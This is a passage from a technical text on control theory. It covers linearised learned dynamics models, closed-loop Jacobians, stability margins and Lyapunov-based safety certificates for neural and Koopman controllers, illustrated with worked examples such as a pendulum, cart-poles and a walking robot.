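An optimiser can use this to adjust φ to lower the cost of the predicted next state. Over several steps, φ also affects later states, and each step's closed-loop Jacobian propagates those effects.

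Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid controller this way in *SuperMimic*, using a neural network to model the dynamics. They held the model fixed, ran the policy in it for 32 steps and differentiated the total reward. After three hours of training on one GPU, the controller scored higher than one trained for seven days on 128 GPUs. The slower method, common in reinforcement learning, treats the dynamics as a black box and estimates the gradient from how well randomly sampled actions turn out.

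Errors in a model carry over to gradients computed through it, and in a single step the error in B̂ matters most. The earlier pair (0.37, −0.22) fits the transitions logged under u = −0.6x but has the wrong sign for b. Suppose an optimiser uses this model to choose the gain k in u = −kx that minimises the squared next state. The predicted next state is (0.37 + 0.22k)x, so the optimiser lowers k to about −1.67, where the model predicts a return to the centre in one step. On the true system, where b has the opposite sign, that policy multiplies a small deviation by about 2.77 at each step.

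The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that inaccurate dynamics in large learned models can lead a policy towards behaviour that succeeds only inside the model. A second survey, *Physical AI* (2026), adds that a policy trained on old data may choose actions that the data do not contain, and recommends fresh data and independent physical tests. Liao and colleagues keep collecting transitions with the current policy and add noise to its actions to widen the range in the model's training data. This reduces the problem during training, but the optimiser still favours policies that the model's errors make look good. A safety check that uses the same model will share those errors.

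A policy can also fail when the model's predictions are accurate but the derivative is wrong. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Koopman Structure Does Not Help Differentiable World Models*, put a different kind of model into the SuperMimic training procedure. In one variant, the action affected the prediction both directly and through an encoder. When derivatives passed through both routes, the policy tracked its reference motions about as well as it did with their other main models. Blocking the derivative through the encoder left the prediction function unchanged, but the policy failed on all 40 motion clips within 2,000 iterations.

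### The one-step error under a policy

To see how wrong ĝ can be, write A, B and c for the true Jacobians and the true successor of the reference pair. Subtracting the model from the true closed loop gives

g(x) − ĝ(x) = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)π(x) + (c − ĉ) + R(x, π(x))

The last term is the remainder at the pair (x, π(x)), and everything before it is estimation error. Suppose the errors in Â, B̂ and ĉ are at most ε_A, ε_B and ε_c. Suppose also that π(0) = 0 and that the policy has gain k, meaning ‖π(x)‖ ≤ k‖x‖. The squared distance of the pair from the reference is then ‖x‖² + ‖π(x)‖² ≤ (1 + k²)‖x‖², so

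‖g(x) − ĝ(x)‖ ≤ (ε_A + kε_B)‖x‖ + ε_c + (L/2)(1 + k²)‖x‖²

A gain of 10 multiplies the effect of an error in B̂ by 10 and the remainder bound by 101. The remainder can grow by that full factor, as it does if we add a term 0.2u² to the running example. At x = 0.1 with no action, the remainder is 0.002. Under the policy u = −10x, the action is −1 and the remainder is 0.2 × (0.01 + 1) = 0.202, about twice the deviation.

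For some systems this bound is far too pessimistic. In the running example proper the action enters linearly, so the remainder is 0.2x² whatever the gain, and the bound for a gain of 10 is 101 times too large. An analyst who can bound the curvature separately for state–state, state–action and action–action pairs may replace L(1 + k²) with

L_xx + 2kL_xu + k²L_uu

In many mechanical systems L_uu is small because forces add linearly. The mixed term is harder to neglect. Abuduweili and Liu note that, for a pole on a cart, a push on the cart can affect the pole's acceleration with opposite signs in the hanging and upright positions.

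Bounding the errors in Â and B̂ separately can also overestimate the closed-loop error, because the two errors may cancel. For the fitted pair (0.5, 0), the errors are 0.6 and 1. With k = 0.6, the separate bounds add up to 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, but the actual error in the closed-loop slope is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. Abuduweili and Liu therefore bound the estimation error only for the combinations of state and action that the policy produces.

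So the neighbourhood where the model is good lies in the joint space of states and actions. If the data cover a radius q in that space, the bound guarantees that (x, π(x)) stays inside it only for ‖x‖ ≤ q/√(1 + k²), about a tenth of q for a gain of 10. Suppose the running example's log contains states up to 0.5 and, under the original policy, actions up to 0.3. A retrained policy with a gain of 10 applies an action of −5 at x = 0.5. The log covers this state, but the action is nearly seventeen times as large as any in the log. A check that only compares states with the training data would miss this. The gain also depends on units, so the analyst should calculate it in the same scaled coordinates as the distance.

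The bound assumed that the policy's action at the reference state is the reference action. If the two differ by d, the remainder can be as large as (L/2)‖d‖² even at the reference state. Ge and colleagues measured the effect of a badly chosen reference action by linearising a trained neural model of their simulated humanoid's dynamics in the action only. The linearised model predicted as accurately as the full network when the reference was the action the policy would take without exploration noise, but its error was 31 times as large when the reference was the average action in the data. Small variations in the action at any one state had an almost linear effect, but the policy's actions vary so widely from state to state that the average action is a poor reference for most states.

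### Policies with kinks, limits and jumps

The formula Â + B̂Dπ(x) needs a policy with a derivative. Many neural policies use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions that collapses to Wx + b. The composed map is then

ĝ(x) = (Â + B̂W)x + (B̂b + ĉ)

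In *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019) compute W, b and the boundaries of the cell of states that share one switching pattern. Each cell has its own matrix. With N units, there can be up to 2^N cells, so they compute the cell around a given state when they need it instead of listing them all.

Inside a cell, the composed map has a derivative that describes it exactly up to the cell's edge. That edge may be close to the equilibrium. In Abuduweili and Liu's experiments, which mostly used ReLU encoders, the equilibria were guaranteed only to be at least about 0.00001 from the nearest switching boundary.

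At the boundary, the map has a kink and no ordinary derivative. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives the standard substitute, which for a single output is the set of gradients on the adjoining cells and all their weighted averages. Automatic differentiation still returns a number, but it need not belong to this set. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x), which has slope ⅓ to the left of zero and 2 to the right. At zero, the software returns 0 under the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 there.

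This can make a stable system look unstable, or an unstable one look stable. Suppose a policy applies the negative of that function to a system with a = 1.1 and b = 1. The closed-loop slopes are about 0.77 on the left and −0.9 on the right, so small deviations die out, but the software returns an unstable slope of 1.1. If the policy instead applies the function with a plus sign to a system with a = 0.9 and the same b, the true slopes are about 1.23 and 2.9, but the software returns a stable 0.9.

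An equilibrium can lie exactly on a kink, even though a randomly chosen state almost never does. In a ReLU network without bias terms, every first-layer unit is at its kink when the input is zero, and zero is often the target. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) proves that, with bias terms and consistent conventions, automatic differentiation returns a valid generalised derivative. The proof covers derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, but a stability check needs them with respect to the state. Calculating the Jacobian at several points close to the equilibrium will usually reveal a kink. If the Jacobians differ, a single Lyapunov function that decreases under all of them is sufficient to show stability. In two or more dimensions, checking that each Jacobian is stable by itself is not enough, because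 a trajectory that alternates between cells can still grow.

Action limits create kinks too. When every action variable is at its limit, Dπ is zero and the closed-loop Jacobian is Â, because the policy still acts but no longer responds to small changes in the state. In the clipped example above, the composed map's slope rises from 0.5 to 1.1 at x = 1. The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters also vanishes, so an optimiser gets no information about how to improve the policy. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) describes this difficulty in flat and saturated regions and notes that it persists even when the model is accurate.

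Discrete choices make the policy jump. Sadraddini and colleagues treat a decision tree as a policy with a constant action in each cell, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. The derivative of such a policy can be correct but misleading. Suppose the vehicle in the running example applies −0.3 when x is zero or positive and 0.3 when x is negative. Once inside the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, the true loop never leaves it, because each jump sends the state back. Yet the slope of the loop near zero is about 1.1 on both sides, which suggests that deviations grow. The slope correctly describes how two nearby states on the same side move apart, but it does not determine whether the loop stays in the interval.

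Wang, Weng and Daniel use a network verifier to bound the policy's actions over a box of measurements. They then check that the linear model stays in the box for any actions of that size and any allowed model error. The method doesn't use derivatives, so it works for discontinuous policies. It can also give a much tighter bound than a Lipschitz constant. The clipped policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.6, which would allow an action of 1.8 at x = 3, while a direct bound on the output gives 0.6. On a cart-pole task, their certificate was five times better than one based on a Lipschitz constant. Their basic theorem requires a system that is stable without control, which makes sense because a bound on an action's size leaves out its direction. They extend it to unstable systems separately.

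For a policy that samples its actions, the linear model's average next state is Âx + B̂μ(x) + ĉ, where μ(x) is the average action. This average can be differentiable in x even if the actions are discrete, provided that their probabilities change smoothly with the state. The derivative describes the mean of many runs from the same state, and a single run can behave quite differently. If the actions have Gaussian noise that reaches the state, no bounded set is invariant with certainty, so the analyst has to truncate the noise or accept a guarantee that holds only with some probability.

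### Policies that act on a learned encoding

Some controllers act on an encoded state z = Φ(x) instead of on x directly. The neural Koopman models in Abuduweili and Liu's baseline use such an encoder and predict the next z as Az + Bu, where A and B describe the dynamics of z and are not the Jacobians of f. The designer chooses a feedback gain K, sets u = −Kz, and checks whether the spectral radius of A − BK is below 1.

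This check concerns a loop that never runs on the robot. In the latent loop, the model's prediction of z becomes its own next input. In the deployed loop, the physical system produces the next state and the controller encodes it again. Treating the encoder as part of the policy, π(x) = −KΦ(x), puts the deployed loop in the form used so far. If J is the encoder's Jacobian at the target, the closed-loop Jacobian is

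F = A_f − B_f KJ

where A_f and B_f are the Jacobians of the physical system. Stability depends on F, and A − BK can be stable when F is not.

Abuduweili and Liu demonstrate this on the system that serves here as the running example, f(x, u) = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u. Their encoding is z = (x, x²), and they consider a model with

A = [1.1, 0.2; −0.1, 0.9] and B = [1; −0.75]

The semicolons separate rows. The first row reproduces f, so the model predicts the next state exactly from any state and action. The second row predicts the square of the next state poorly. A standard optimal-control calculation gives K ≈ (0.022, −0.863). The latent loop has eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.38, so the controller passes the test. In the deployed loop the action is −0.022x + 0.863x². The squared term has zero slope at x = 0, so the true slope there is 1.1 − 0.022 = 1.078.

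Starting from x = 0.01, both loops reach x ≈ 0.0109 after one step. But the latent loop's second coordinate, which represents x², is about −0.0008, and a square cannot be negative. The latent loop multiplies this value by the large gain, which produces a corrective action more than six times as strong as the deployed controller's. The deployed controller encodes the real state and gets x² ≈ 0.0001, so its action includes almost none of this correction. After 30 steps the latent loop predicts a state of 0.0027, while the true state has grown to 1.29.

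Their remedy is to make the latent model agree to first order with the physical system at the target, which requires AJ = JA_f and B = JB_f. When A_f and B_f are unknown, they use the local linear fit instead. In the example, this sets the −0.1 and the −0.75 to zero, and the same calculation then gives K ≈ (0.703, 0.199) and a true slope of about 0.4.

This matching distinguished their 40 stable controllers from the 40 standard Koopman controllers, ten per system, that passed the latent test but were unstable on the simulated systems. They also multiplied each feedback gain by each of 80 factors between 0.05 and 4 and compared the stability verdicts for the two loops. The verdicts agreed for 14% of the standard model–gain pairs and all the matched ones.

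Prediction error did not indicate whether a controller would be stable. On one cart-pole, the standard models and models trained with an extra penalty on latent prediction error had almost the same error over 14 steps, 0.013 and 0.012. Yet none of the ten controllers from the standard models was stable, while all ten from the penalised models were. The penalty did not work reliably, since it stabilised none of the ten controllers on a cart with two linked poles. Two published methods that build stability into the latent model produced no stable controller in 80 attempts. A model that is stable without control cannot match the first-order behaviour of a system that falls over without it.

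Combining the local fit with the controller's derivative was accurate, which makes it useful for checking an existing controller. Across 129 trained models, the resulting spectral radius differed from the simulator's by a median of 0.0002. The latent model was much less reliable as a safety filter, which overrides actions predicted to break a limit. On one cart-pole benchmark, standard controllers filtered with the latent model still violated limits in 41% of episodes, compared with none when the filter used the local linear fit. On a second, the figures were 86% and 72%, so a better local model did not make a bad controller safe there.

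Ge and colleagues found latent rollouts unreliable in the opposite direction, because their latent dynamics overstated the instability. The spectral radius was about 2, while the humanoid's real tendency to fall corresponds to about 1.08. In a variant with bounded latent dynamics, a policy trained for 4,000 iterations on rollouts that encoded the state only at the start reached 26% of the maximum reward, compared with 71% for one trained on rollouts that encoded it again at every step.

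Similar caution applies to stability measures of a policy's internal dynamics. *SALSA-RL* (2025) calculates a spectral radius for how a policy's actions evolve in a latent space, and states that this does not measure the stability of the physical closed loop.

### Fitting the closed loop directly

An analyst interested in only one policy can skip the composition and regress the next state on the current state, x′ ≈ F̂x + ĉ. This leaves n(n + 1) unknowns instead of n(n + m + 1), or 420 instead of 620 for a robot with 20 state variables and 10 actions. The actions do not have to vary independently of the state, because the regression does not estimate A and B separately. But the linear fit then has to approximate the policy's curvature as well as that of the dynamics, whereas composition can keep the policy exact.

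Li, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, used direct fitting on Cassie, a two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom and a neural walking policy. The inputs were the four commands that the policy follows (forward speed, sideways speed, height and turning rate), and the outputs were the measured values of those four quantities. They did not model the joints. They varied one command at a time in a simulator, using steps, ramps and oscillations, and fitted a separate linear model with three internal states to each command and its output.

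For one of Li and colleagues' two policies, the fits scored about 80% for forward speed, 56% for sideways speed, 86% for height and 66% for turning rate. A score of 80% means the typical error is a fifth of the output's variation. Filtering out the rapid sway of walking raised the two lower scores to about 83% and 82%. All four fitted models were stable, although the fitting procedure did not enforce stability. Li and colleagues then used the linear models to plan safe paths for the robot.

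This simple model describes the walking robot surprisingly well, given that each footfall is an abrupt event. The contact dynamics are still present, but the policy and the averaging over many steps keep them from showing in these four outputs. The scores are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the predictions covered only five samples (2.5 milliseconds at 2,000 samples per second) and the linear behaviour held only when the commands changed slowly enough. A model of speed and height can also be stable while an oscillation that barely affects the outputs grows in some joint.

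The fitted model is also tied to its policy. Li and colleagues found roughly linear behaviour under both of their policies, but they had to collect data and fit models for each. After any retraining, the old F̂ no longer describes the closed loop and can't be used to predict how the new one will behave. With separate estimates of A and B, the analyst can insert the new policy and recalculate the Jacobian without new data, as long as the new actions stay within the range of the old data.

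## From stability at a point to safety over a region

The closed-loop Jacobian F = A + B·Dπ(x̄) is usually enough to determine whether an equilibrium is stable. Lyapunov's indirect method applies to any closed-loop map with a continuous derivative near the equilibrium. If the spectral radius of F is below 1, every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges to it. If the spectral radius is above 1, the equilibrium is unstable. If it is exactly 1, the Jacobian is not enough to determine stability. For example, the loops x′ = x − x³ and x′ = x + x³ both have slope 1 at zero, but small deviations shrink to zero in the first and grow in the second.

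The proof shows why the method gives no size for the stable neighbourhood. When the spectral radius is below 1, there is a way of measuring distance in which F multiplies the length of every vector by at most some ϑ < 1. The remainder shrinks faster than the distance to the equilibrium, so close enough to the equilibrium it is less than (1 − ϑ)/2 times that distance. Each step then multiplies the distance by at most (1 + ϑ)/2, which is below 1. How close is close enough depends on the remainder, which the derivative at the equilibrium does not determine. For example, the loops x′ = 0.5x + 0.2x² and x′ = 0.5x + 50x² have the same Jacobian at zero, but the first recovers from positive deviations below 2.5 and the second only from those below 0.01.

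### How much error a stability verdict can absorb

An analyst with a fitted model knows F̂ = Â + B̂·Dπ(x̄) instead of F. Suppose the difference F̂ − F has a spectral norm of at most η, meaning that it cannot stretch any vector by more than that factor. Whether F̂ and F must agree about stability depends on the real stability radius:

r(F̂) = the smallest spectral norm of a real matrix Δ such that F̂ + Δ has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1

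If η < r(F̂), then F̂ and F are either both stable or both unstable. The eigenvalues change continuously along the straight line from F̂ to F, so stability can change only if an eigenvalue reaches the unit circle. This cannot happen, because every matrix on the line is within η of F̂, and no matrix that close has an eigenvalue on the circle.

With one state variable, the stability radius is 1 − |F̂|, or 0.5 in the running example. With more variables, it can be far smaller than the gap between the spectral radius and 1. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but changing the lower-left entry from 0 to 0.025 moves one of them to 1. The upright pendulum under u = −3θ − 2ω is less fragile. Its closed-loop matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.906, which is 0.094 below 1, and a stability radius between 0.064 and 0.069.

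Computing the exact radius requires an awkward optimisation, but a lower bound is enough for a proof. Abuduweili and Liu get a simple one by computing the smallest singular value of sI − F̂ at m equally spaced points s on the unit circle and subtracting 2·sin(π/2m) from the lowest value. The subtraction, about 0.003 with 1,000 points, is needed because the lowest sampled value can exceed the true minimum over the circle.

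### The margin test and its assumptions

The remaining ingredient is η. As before, the noise and the remainder of transition i together are at most

ϱᵢ = (L/2)dᵢ² + ε

where dᵢ is its distance from the reference pair and ε bounds the error in the recorded next state. The weighted sum that Abuduweili and Liu use to bound the estimation error is

η = Σᵢ wᵢ·ϱᵢ·‖Γᵀgᵢ‖

Here gᵢ consists of the first n + m entries of (Σⱼ wⱼzⱼzⱼᵀ)⁻¹zᵢ and measures how strongly transition i affects the coefficients. The matrix Γ stacks the identity on top of the policy's Jacobian, which restricts the bound to combinations of state and action that the policy produces.

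In the running example, suppose an analyst regresses the next state directly on the current state, with half the transitions starting at +q and half at −q. The formula reduces to η = 0.2q + ε/q. For q = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, η is 0.12. The fitted slope is then between 0.48 and 0.52, so the stability radius is at least 0.48 and the test passes easily.

The theorem behind the test requires all of the following:

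- The target is a known equilibrium, and the policy's action there keeps the system at it.
- The policy has a derivative at the target, and its actions do not reach their limits nearby.
- The open-loop dynamics are twice continuously differentiable on a convex neighbourhood that contains the target and every transition in the fit, and L bounds the second derivatives throughout it.
- The recorded states and actions are exact, and each recorded next state is off by at most ε.
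- The weighted regression has full rank.
- No eigenvalue of F̂ lies exactly on the unit circle.

If η < r(F̂), the equilibrium is stable when the spectral radius of F̂ is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. If η ≥ r(F̂), the test is inconclusive, which is not evidence of instability.

If the states and actions may be off by up to b, the analyst can account for this by adding b to every distance and increasing ε by b times a bound on the size of the open-loop Jacobian. The worst-case bound holds for every Γ at once, so a designer may choose the policy using the same data that produced the fit. If the noise is independent with mean zero, a smaller bound holds with high probability, but the designer can no longer use the same data to choose the policy, because noise that shifted the fit may also have shifted the policy.

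### Results on simulated cart-poles

Abuduweili and Liu applied the test to 40 controllers for carts balancing one pole or two linked poles. Twenty had learned models that matched the local linear fit at the target, and the other 20 were standard Koopman controllers. According to the simulators' Jacobians, all of the matched controllers were stable and none of the standard ones were. In each of six data regimes, including one that used only 400 transitions near the target, all 20 matched controllers passed the test and no standard controller did.

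In a seventh regime, a double cart-pole with a higher noise bound of one millionth, none of the matched controllers passed, although all were stable. Two features of the set-up plausibly explain why even this small bound was too large. The linear fit used transitions within 0.005 of the target, so the formula divides the noise by a very small distance. The double cart-pole is also hard to stabilise, and the matched controllers had spectral radii as high as 0.9949, which left little margin.

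These results are not yet proofs, because the curvature bound was an estimate. In 20 of the 100 near-target cart-pole fits, the estimated bound was smaller than the simulator's true curvature, so an assumption of the theorem was false. The calculated η still exceeded the true Jacobian error in all 100 fits, presumably because adding up worst cases leaves a lot of slack. That slack makes a wrong verdict less likely, but a certificate can't rely on it without a bound on its size. The rest of this section takes the curvature and noise bounds as given.

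The test can also establish instability. When Abuduweili and Liu estimated each controller's equilibrium from 400 transitions instead of assuming it was known, the test correctly classified 43 of 105 standard controllers and was inconclusive for the other 62. A designer can make passing more likely by choosing a controller with a larger stability radius. With the matched models, this requires recalculating the feedback gain for different cost weights but no retraining.

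### Deriving a region

To certify a region, the analyst has to account for the remainder at a definite distance from the equilibrium, not just "close enough" to it. The derivation below follows the invariant-set theorem of Abuduweili and Liu, with the equilibrium at zero.

Begin with a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀSx. Pick any positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity, and solve the linear equation

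F̂ᵀSF̂ − S = −Q

It has a positive definite solution S whenever the spectral radius of F̂ is below 1. The square root of V serves as a distance, written ‖x‖_S, whose level sets are ellipsoids. In this distance the fitted linear map shrinks every vector:

‖F̂x‖_S ≤ ϑ‖x‖_S with ϑ < 1

This is the contraction factor, and 1 − ϑ is the budget available for all errors.

The true loop differs from F̂x in two ways. The estimation error adds at most η‖x‖ in ordinary distance. The remainder adds at most (L₂/2)‖x‖² + (L₃/6)‖x‖³, where L₂ bounds the second derivatives of the closed loop at the equilibrium and L₃ bounds its third derivatives over the neighbourhood. For states within a distance r of zero, the remainder is therefore at most (L₂r/2 + L₃r²/6)‖x‖. Converting from ordinary distance to ‖·‖_S can cost a factor of √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S. Adding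 everything gives

‖g(x)‖_S ≤ [ϑ + √κ·(η + L₂r/2 + L₃r²/6)]·‖x‖_S

The radius r is acceptable if the bracket is at most 1. The next state is then no farther from zero than the current one in the norm ‖·‖_S. Every ellipsoid V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the ball of radius r is therefore invariant, and it fits if c is at most r² times the smallest eigenvalue of S. The ball itself may not be invariant, because a state can move outwards in ordinary distance while V falls. If the bracket is strictly below 1, every trajectory that starts in such an ellipsoid also converges to zero.

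The ellipsoid must contain only permitted states where the curvature bounds hold and the policy's actions stay within their limits. The theorem also assumes a linear policy. A neural policy would add its own curvature to L₂ and L₃, and a ReLU policy has no second derivative to bound at its kinks. Abduweili and Liu avoid these problems by switching to a linear controller once the state enters the ellipsoid. The guarantee holds only from that switch onward, and only at the sampled time steps.

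### The running example and the pendulum

For the running example ϑ = 0.5, κ = 1, L₂ = 0.4 and L₃ = 0. With an exact Jacobian the condition is

0.5 + 0.2r ≤ 1

so r = 2.5. The certified interval runs from −2.5 to 2.5. Trajectories from strictly inside it converge to zero, while a vehicle that starts at exactly 2.5 stays there.

The true basin of attraction, the set of all starting points that converge to zero, is (−5, 2.5). The certificate is therefore exact on the right but reaches only half the true distance on the left. The bound depends only on the size of the remainder, so it covers the worst case, in which the squared term pushes the vehicle outwards. This happens on the right, but on the left the term pushes the vehicle back towards the centre.

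The loop is not safe from every start with |x| ≤ 3, so no better certificate could prove that it is. The largest invariant set within the limit runs from −3 to 2.5, and the certificate covers 5 of its 5.5 units of length.

The same inequality gives the margin. For a region of radius r, the slope error that the proof can absorb is 0.5 − 0.2r.

| Radius of the region | Budget used by the remainder | Slope error the proof can absorb |
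|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row is the stability radius again. The larger the region, the less fitting error the proof can tolerate. Suppose the analyst fits the closed loop to states spread over [0, 0.2], which gives a slope of 0.54, and has a valid error bound of 0.04. The condition becomes 0.54 + 0.04 + 0.2r ≤ 1, so r falls to 2.1. A cruder curvature bound reduces r more. If the analyst knows only that L = 0.4 bounds the open-loop second derivatives in every direction, the policy's gain of 0.6 raises the coefficient of r from 0.2 to 0.272, and r falls to 1.84 even with a perfect fit.

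The pendulum brings in the factor √κ. Its second derivatives vanish at the upright position, so the leading part of the remainder is cubic. With h = 0.1 and Q equal to the identity, the condition is approximately

0.965 + 2.0·(η + r²/60) ≤ 1

With no estimation error, this gives r ≈ 1.02, and the ellipse contains starts from rest at tilts up to 0.53 radians, or about 30 degrees. With η = 0.01, the largest tilt falls to 0.34 radians. Above η ≈ 0.0175, this choice of S certifies no region, although the stability conclusion still holds for errors more than three times as large. If the motor's torque cannot exceed 1 in these units, the largest tilt is 0.25 radians even with a perfect fit, because a larger ellipse would include states where the policy reaches that limit.

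### Semidefinite programs with the remainder as noise

Instead of fitting one model and then bounding its error, one can use a semidefinite program to search directly for a controller and a Lyapunov function that work for every linear model consistent with the data. Such a program optimises over matrices, with the constraint that certain combinations of them have no negative eigenvalues, and solvers can reliably find its global optimum.

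Guo, De Persis and Tesi developed a method of this type for nonlinear systems that treats the Taylor remainder as bounded noise. Suppose the running example's log contains a single closed-loop transition, from 1 to 0.7. The remainder at 1 is at most 0.2, so the true slope is between 0.5 and 0.9, and every slope in that range is stable. To certify a region, the analyst must also allow for the remainder at the states where the loop will run. For the worst slope, this requires 0.9 + 0.2r ≤ 1, so r can be at most 0.5. A transition from 0.2 to 0.108 narrows the range of slopes to between 0.5 and 0.58 and raises the limit on r to 2.1.

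With matrices, an analyst can't check the consistent models one at a time. The usual approach collects the unknown errors in a matrix D, assumes a bound DDᵀ ≤ ΔΔᵀ, and removes D from the stability condition with an inequality that holds for any vectors v and w and any α > 0:

2vᵀDw ≤ α·vᵀΔΔᵀv + (1/α)·wᵀw

The right-hand side contains only known quantities. Because it must cover the worst D at every state, a controller that would work for the actual system can fail the condition.

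Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, note that the Taylor method has the advantage of working without knowledge of which functions appear in the dynamics. They add that the controller and the Lyapunov function must be linear or polynomials of a fixed degree, and that the guarantee stays local because the remainder grows with distance from the expansion point.

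### Ellipsoids that follow a neural model

Another approach is to relinearise at each state the system is expected to visit. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) does this with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same transitions. Its safety filter plans several steps ahead and changes a learning agent's action if it cannot find a safe continuation. The filter surrounds each planned state with an ellipsoid meant to contain every state the real system could reach. At each step, it maps the ellipsoid through the ensemble's average Jacobian, including the effect of a feedback controller, and enlarges it to allow for noise and linearisation error. The allowance for linearisation error grows with the square of the ellipsoid's size, as the remainder bound does, and with the spread of the feedback actions.

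In the running example, with starting states between 1.8 and 2.2, linearising at 2 gives a much tighter interval than linearising at zero. The slope at 2 is 1.3, so the centre moves to 1.8 and the half-width grows from 0.2 to 0.268, including an allowance for the remainder. The predicted interval is therefore 1.532 to 2.068, close to the true interval of 1.548 to 2.068. Linearising at zero and allowing for the largest remainder in the interval would give −0.07 to 2.07, which is about four times as wide.

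Every predicted ellipsoid must lie within the safety limits, and the last one must also lie inside a set already known to be invariant. The method therefore needs an initial invariant set, which it then extends. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume an initial controller that comes with such a set.

Their guarantee also depends on strong assumptions about the networks. The theorem assumes that wherever the networks disagree little compared with the predicted noise, the model's bias is negligible and its noise estimate is no smaller than the true noise, which amounts to setting the estimation error to zero there. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, so this assumption is harder to defend than a bound on curvature. Frauenknecht and colleagues report far safer exploration than with earlier filters based on neural networks, but their experiments used a simplified version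 of the filter, so the results support the practical design more than the theorem.

### Neural controllers checked by a solver

The level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, but the true safe region may have quite a different shape. Hu and colleagues train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, then use the solver dReal to check the Lyapunov conditions over a whole box of states. The solver divides the box into small cells and computes, for each cell, an interval containing every value the relevant expressions can take there. If a cell fails, they add states from around it to the training data and continue training.

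The solver cannot verify the Lyapunov conditions near the equilibrium. Both the Lyapunov function and its rate of change are zero there, so in any cell close enough to it the calculated intervals include zero, and the solver cannot confirm a strict inequality. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the solver's check and cover it with a linearisation argument like the one above, since the linear model is most accurate there. They compute the closed-loop Jacobian, find a quadratic Lyapunov function with a semidefinite program, and bound the remainder using second derivatives. This gives a threshold radius, and if the ball is smaller than the threshold, every trajectory that enters it converges to the equilibrium.

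The first test was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, on a box from −1 to 1 in each of three variables. The excluded ball had a radius of 0.1, and the threshold was 0.83. The second test was an electromagnet holding up an iron ball, where the excluded ball had a radius of 0.04 and the threshold was 0.062. The second-derivative bounds came from dense sampling, which can miss the maximum. Since the threshold is inversely proportional to these bounds, the Lorenz argument would still hold if the true values were eight times the sampled ones, but the magnet argument would fail if they were 1.6 times as large.

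Hu and colleagues also assume that the true dynamics are a weighted sum of functions from a known list, which may include some that aren't needed. With noise-free data, as in these two tests, the regression recovers the weights exactly, so the certificate doesn't have to account for model error. An analyst who has only a log and no such list can't recover the dynamics this way.

A Lyapunov function can fall throughout a box without the box being safe. In the running example, v(x) = x² falls at every nonzero state between −7.5 and 2.5. From −6 the next state is 4.2, and v drops from 36 to about 17.6, but the state then moves to 5.6 and diverges. Safety follows only for a level set that lies entirely inside the region where v falls, here |x| < 2.5. Hu and colleagues therefore certify a level set inside the box. For the magnet, they found that the function falls over a larger area than any certified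 level set covers.

### How much the certificates leave out

A certificate is conservative if it rejects states that are safe. The pendulum is an extreme case. With unlimited torque, the true loop under u = −3θ − 2ω returns to upright from every angle and velocity. The quadratic function V from the derivation falls at every nonzero state, so its shape does not cause the certified limit of 0.53 radians. The remainder h(sin θ − θ) always acts in the direction that helps the controller, because gravity pulls the tilted pendulum over less strongly than the linear model predicts, but the proof treats the remainder as possibly harmful.

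The analyst can avoid part of the loss by measuring the curvature in the distance ‖·‖_S from the outset. This removes the factor √κ and raises the largest certified tilt from 0.53 to 1.7 radians with the same V. Abuduweili and Liu used this version in their cart-pole experiments, where all 6,982 simulated runs that entered an estimated invariant set then converged without breaking a limit. This result is consistent with the sets being invariant, but it does not measure how many safe states lay outside them.

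Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, measured both stability at a point and safety over a region. Their system's three state variables are an error, its running sum and its latest change. The controller is a PID, the standard industrial design, whose action is a weighted sum of the three. The dynamics are linear apart from a squared-error term with coefficient 0.2. If the other two variables start at zero, the error's first step matches the running example with its sign reversed, and an error of −3 moves to −3.3 and diverges.

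They looked for the largest level set of a quadratic Lyapunov function on which the function falls at every step, and chose the function so that its level set covered as many random starts as possible. With starts drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the certified set contained 88.4% of them, and only 0.52% of all starts diverged in simulation. The certificate therefore excludes 11.6% of starts, of which only about one in 22 diverged.

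This comparison favours the certificate. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues knew the closed loop exactly, so they had no estimation error to subtract and could use the actual squared term instead of a bound on its size. They attribute the gap to the quadratic form of the Lyapunov function. A certificate from a fitted model would also have to allow for estimation error and for the unknown sign of the remainder. The Gaussian puts most starting points near zero, where certification is easiest, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much of the true basin's volume the set covers.

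Adding a squared-error term to the controller, which cancels just over half of the nonlinearity, enlarged the certified set to 99.99% of starts, and none of 100,000 simulated starts diverged. The Jacobian at the equilibrium was the same with and without this term, so a check of stability at that point would have shown no difference between the two controllers.

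## When the error bound is itself estimated from data

The certificates so far assume that the curvature and noise bounds are given. An analyst who has only a log must estimate both from it. The residual of a transition is the distance between the recorded next state and the model's prediction. The largest residual in the log bounds the model's error only at the sampled states, and the error elsewhere in the region may be larger.

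### What can happen between samples

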